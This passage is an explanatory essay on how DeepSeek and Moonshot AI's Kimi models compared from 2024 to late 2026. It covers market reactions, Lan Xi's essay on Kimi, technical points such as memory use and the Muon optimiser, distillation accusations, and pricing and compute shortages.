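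The investors and researchers at Shixiang's closed session on 26 January, the day before the crash, were far less excited. They expected short-term pressure on chip shares, with DeepSeek adding to existing worries about Nvidia's move to a new generation of chips. They did not think DeepSeek damaged Nvidia's long-term prospects, and they expected the company to grow as long as AI did. They thought the real danger would come later, when computing became a commodity like electricity and cheaper specialised chips took over particular tasks.

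They also explained DeepSeek's speed less flatteringly than Hu did, estimating that a follower needs about a tenth of the computing that a pioneer does. They saw no large movement of developers from closed models to DeepSeek, partly because the leading models were better at coding. One participant complained that R1's long reasoning sometimes spoiled answers that had previously been correct.

The group was less reliable on DeepSeek's hardware. According to the summary, the company had about 10,000 old A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s, and the figure of 50,000 chips was "definitely not reality". The summary's own count came from public information, so "definitely" was too confident. But the group judged Nvidia better than the market did the next day.

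## What Lan Xi wrote about DeepSeek afterwards

On 30 March 2026, 36Kr's English edition published Lan Xi's only known signed essay about DeepSeek, "Kimi doesn't have the fate of DeepSeek". Kimi is a chatbot and family of models made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The Chinese original has not been found, so the exact wording of the essay and its title is uncertain. "Fate" probably translates 命, which can also mean luck. The English title sounds like a forecast, but the original could have been a remark about the past, such as "Kimi hasn't had DeepSeek's luck".

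Lan Xi argues that the fame of Moonshot's Kimi in 2024 exceeded its technical influence, and that few people could use its best-known feature, the ability to read two million characters at once. DeepSeek had a low profile at the time. Moonshot later built models that drew serious praise, including talk in *Nature* of "another DeepSeek moment", but none did for Moonshot what R1 had done for DeepSeek.

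### Kimi's fame in 2024

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's co-founder and chief executive, finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019. *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment* (O'Brien, 2026) mentions his love of rock bands. The company's Chinese name, 月之暗面, means "dark side of the moon". According to *DeepSeek Turns Quality Into Margin War*, by the investment research firm Sacra, Moonshot's early advantages were a consumer app and the ability to handle long texts.

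Lan Xi is right about the two-million-character model. Moonshot announced it in March 2024, raising Kimi's input limit tenfold, but people had to apply for a trial to use it.

Memory was probably one reason. Two million Chinese characters come to more than a million tokens, each with its own stored keys and values. Moonshot has not published that model's dimensions, but V3's allow a rough estimate. A model of V3's size, with 61 layers and the standard design, would need about 4 megabytes per token at two bytes per number, or 4 terabytes for a million tokens. One user's text would fill the memory of fifty 80-gigabyte chips. Many developers reduced this about eightfold by sharing keys and values within the model, but that would still take seven chips per user, far too many for a free chatbot. With the compression method DeepSeek published in May 2024, the keys and values would need about 70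 gigabytes, less than one chip.

Technical influence is harder to measure than memory, but what DeepSeek and Moonshot borrowed from each other mostly supports Lan Xi's view of 2024. Machine Heart's *How DeepSeek and Kimi’s Open‑Source Collaboration Is Redefining China’s AI Landscape* compares their methods using the technical report for V4, the model DeepSeek released in April 2026. Both companies use latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced and Moonshot later adopted.

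Both also use Muon, and Moonshot was ahead in using it. Muon is an optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Ordinary updates tend to change a grid of parameters a lot in a few directions and very little in others. Muon makes the change about equally large in every direction, so the model learns more from each training step. The American researcher Keller Jordan devised it in 2024, and Moonshot showed in early 2025 how to use it on large models. V4 came out less than four weeks after Lan Xi's essay, so by then Moonshot's work was also influencing DeepSeek.

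The English essay gives Kimi K2 and K2.5 "10-trillion" parameters, but both have about one trillion. The larger figure must be wrong, since *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes the later Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, as by far the largest open-weight model. The translator probably misread 万亿, the Chinese for one trillion, which combines the characters for ten thousand and a hundred million. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, but it is a reason not to rely on the English wording.

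### Why R1 and not a Kimi model

The essay implies that R1's reception depended on more than its quality. January 2025 was a fairly good test of this, because Moonshot announced its own reasoning model, K1.5, on the day DeepSeek released R1. A week later, DW reported that at least three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had models said to rival OpenAI's o1, but hardly anyone outside the field remembers K1.5.

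Luck is one explanation, but a large practical difference was also that DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone could check what the model could do, run it and build on it. Moonshot published a paper about K1.5 but not its weights. The training cost of DeepSeek's V3 also gave journalists a startling number to print.

Moonshot then became more open. Liu (2026), in a profile published in the magazine *Renwu* a day after Lan Xi's essay, describes a low point at the company on 24 December 2024, when an early employee sat crying in front of more than 30 colleagues. The profile tells this story under the heading "DeepSeek saved us". In July 2025 Moonshot released K2 with open weights, and KrASIA's *Is Kimi K2 strong enough to spark China’s next “DeepSeek moment?”* describes it as following DeepSeek's approach of high performance, low cost and openness. So DeepSeek's success may have helped Kimi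 as well as overshadowing it.

Lan Xi's reference to *Nature* is accurate, but the news item's headline puts "Another DeepSeek moment" in quotation marks (Gibney, 2025), which normally means a journal is reporting someone's opinion. KrASIA writes that *Nature* itself described K2 that way.

ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* recalls early doubts that poorer start-ups could copy DeepSeek, which had a hedge fund's money, and credits K2 with proving those doubts wrong. Evidence that other start-ups could do it should have worried American laboratories more than one unusual company did, but K2 drew a much smaller reaction than R1.

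The case that best fits Lan Xi's argument is Moonshot's release of K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with open weights, in November 2025. Xu (2025), in *Kimi Kimi on the Wall*, notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it as the smartest open-weight model, and that Nvidia's shares did not fall 17% in a day as they had in January. RADII's *Beijing-Based Moonshot AI Just Left DeepSeek in the Dust With New Launch* likewise says that readers expecting another shock might feel underwhelmed, since strong models made in China on small budgets had become normal.

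K1.5 came out at the same time as R1 but without open weights, while K2 Thinking had open weights but came out later. Neither caused a shock, which suggests that R1 needed both its timing and its open weights to cause one. Two cases can't prove this, especially as the models differed in other ways, but it is a better explanation than luck alone. Investors can only learn once that a Chinese company can come close to the American frontier. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that most people loosely following AI probably knew of no Chinese laboratories at the start of 2025. He thought that DeepSeek, Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen were all becoming household names by November.

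If being first mattered that much, DeepSeek could not repeat its success either. DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, in April 2026. The developer Simon Willison, whose running notes *111 posts tagged “ai-in-china”* cover most of that year's releases, summed it up as "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price", a description that would also have fit V3 or R1. Developers were interested, but V4 did not set off a reaction like the one in January 2025, and it scored slightly below Moonshot's K2.6 on Artificial Analysis's index.

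### The reaction to Kimi K3

Lan Xi's title, read as a forecast, held for less than four months. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before China's leader, Xi Jinping, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. O'Brien compared the hype to the panic of early 2025. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported on the mood in Silicon Valley. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) quoted Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, as saying that American laboratories were "clearly worried". He reasoned that their chief executives would hardly lobby Washington against open weights unless they saw a serious competitor. Krikorian was not neutral, since Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, but his inference is reasonable.

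*Kimi K3*, in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, called K3 the closest that open models had come to the frontier since R1. DeepSeek got close with R1 by turning to reasoning models faster than many American companies, while Moonshot did so with K3 by improving and scaling up things everyone already knew about, such as data, algorithms and model design. That work is slower, and other companies would find it harder to match in a few months.

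The two shocks also had different implications for chipmakers. In January 2025 investors feared that good models would need fewer chips. K3 has more than four times as many parameters as V3, and O'Brien cites Bank of America analysts who found it the most expensive Chinese model yet, but half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That threatens the profits of companies that sell access to closed models, but gives investors no obvious reason to sell Nvidia shares. The analyst Patrick Moorhead similarly thought K3 might be good for parts of the industry while making it harder for Anthropic and OpenAI to earn money. He called the response an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one DeepSeek had met. O'Brien reports no fall in share prices.

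K3 did share DeepSeek's political troubles. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of improper "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. After K3 came out, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of building it by secretly copying Anthropic's models, and the US government threatened sanctions. DW's *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制* ("US warns of sanctions on Chinese AI companies; Beijing accuses US firms of distillation and threatens countermeasures") reports that China's commerce ministry denied the accusation and accused American companies of the same thing.

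Anthropic linked more than 3.4 million exchanges, made through hundreds of fake accounts, to Moonshot. If that is correct, Moonshot probably gained something from them. But Anthropic published the count five months before K3, so the count can't show how much of K3 came from copying.

Lan Xi's title can still be defended if it meant that Kimi had missed its chance at a single world-changing week. K3 arguably confirms this, because even its admirers described the event by comparing it with DeepSeek. But K3 proved the essay wrong if Lan Xi meant that Moonshot would keep being underrated.

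### DeepSeek and Kimi at the end of 2026

Moonshot moved further ahead on 23 October, when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with 58. K3.1 Pro was about to become open-weight, and Willison wrote that no open-weight model had ever scored so well against the frontier. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026) measured how long open models take to match closed models' scores. K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model by this measure, 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

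The launch also brought back the question of whether Kimi deserved its fame. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported allegations that paid influencers had promoted Moonshot. Even if that is true, influencers could not have raised the score from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests. Kimi's reputation now had independent evidence behind it, whereas in 2024 it had rested heavily on a feature that few people could try.

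DeepSeek was still strong, mainly on price. Artificial Analysis estimated that the version of V4 Flash released on 31 July cost about three cents per task, while models of similar or lower ability cost ten times as much. The larger V4 Pro was less impressive: its August version, with 1.7 trillion parameters, scored only one point higher than a Qwen model with 27 billion. DeepSeek had no obvious announcement page for that version. According to Willison, its benchmark results apparently went out in DeepSeek's official WeChat group, someone copied them to Reddit, where moderators deleted the post, and someone else copied them to the forum Hacker News.

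DeepSeek's standing among Chinese users depended less on benchmarks. When V4.1 Flash appeared in September, the Chinese media account 字母AI wrote in *DeepSeek“推倒重来”* (2026) ("DeepSeek starts over") that praise filled the internet and people were again calling DeepSeek's founder "Saint Liang". Zhang traces the nickname to programmers grateful for prices so low that they looked like charity. As far as the coverage shows, Moonshot's lead on the index has not brought Yang similar admiration, so Lan Xi's contrast between the two companies still holds in this respect.

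DeepSeek's charity had limits, though, and in August it raised its prices overall and began charging more at busy times. In June it had taken its first outside money, in a round of about 51 billion yuan that included about 20 billion from Liang himself. Zhang also cites reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, with a release expected in 2027.

Both companies were short of computing power. Lan Xi's essay mentions unmet demand, and Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it could not serve them. Open weights partly solve this because other companies can run the model in their own data centres. When Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models.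 Moonshot's licence requires large businesses that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with it first, so it can still earn money from some of this use.

DeepSeek's own app ran into the same shortage in November. TMTPost's *DeepSeek限额，C端付费的前奏？* (2026) ("DeepSeek sets limits: a prelude to charging consumers?") reports that the company introduced daily quotas, which some people used up in under two hours. The company also capped each input at about 40,000 characters, a fiftieth of what Moonshot had advertised in March 2024.
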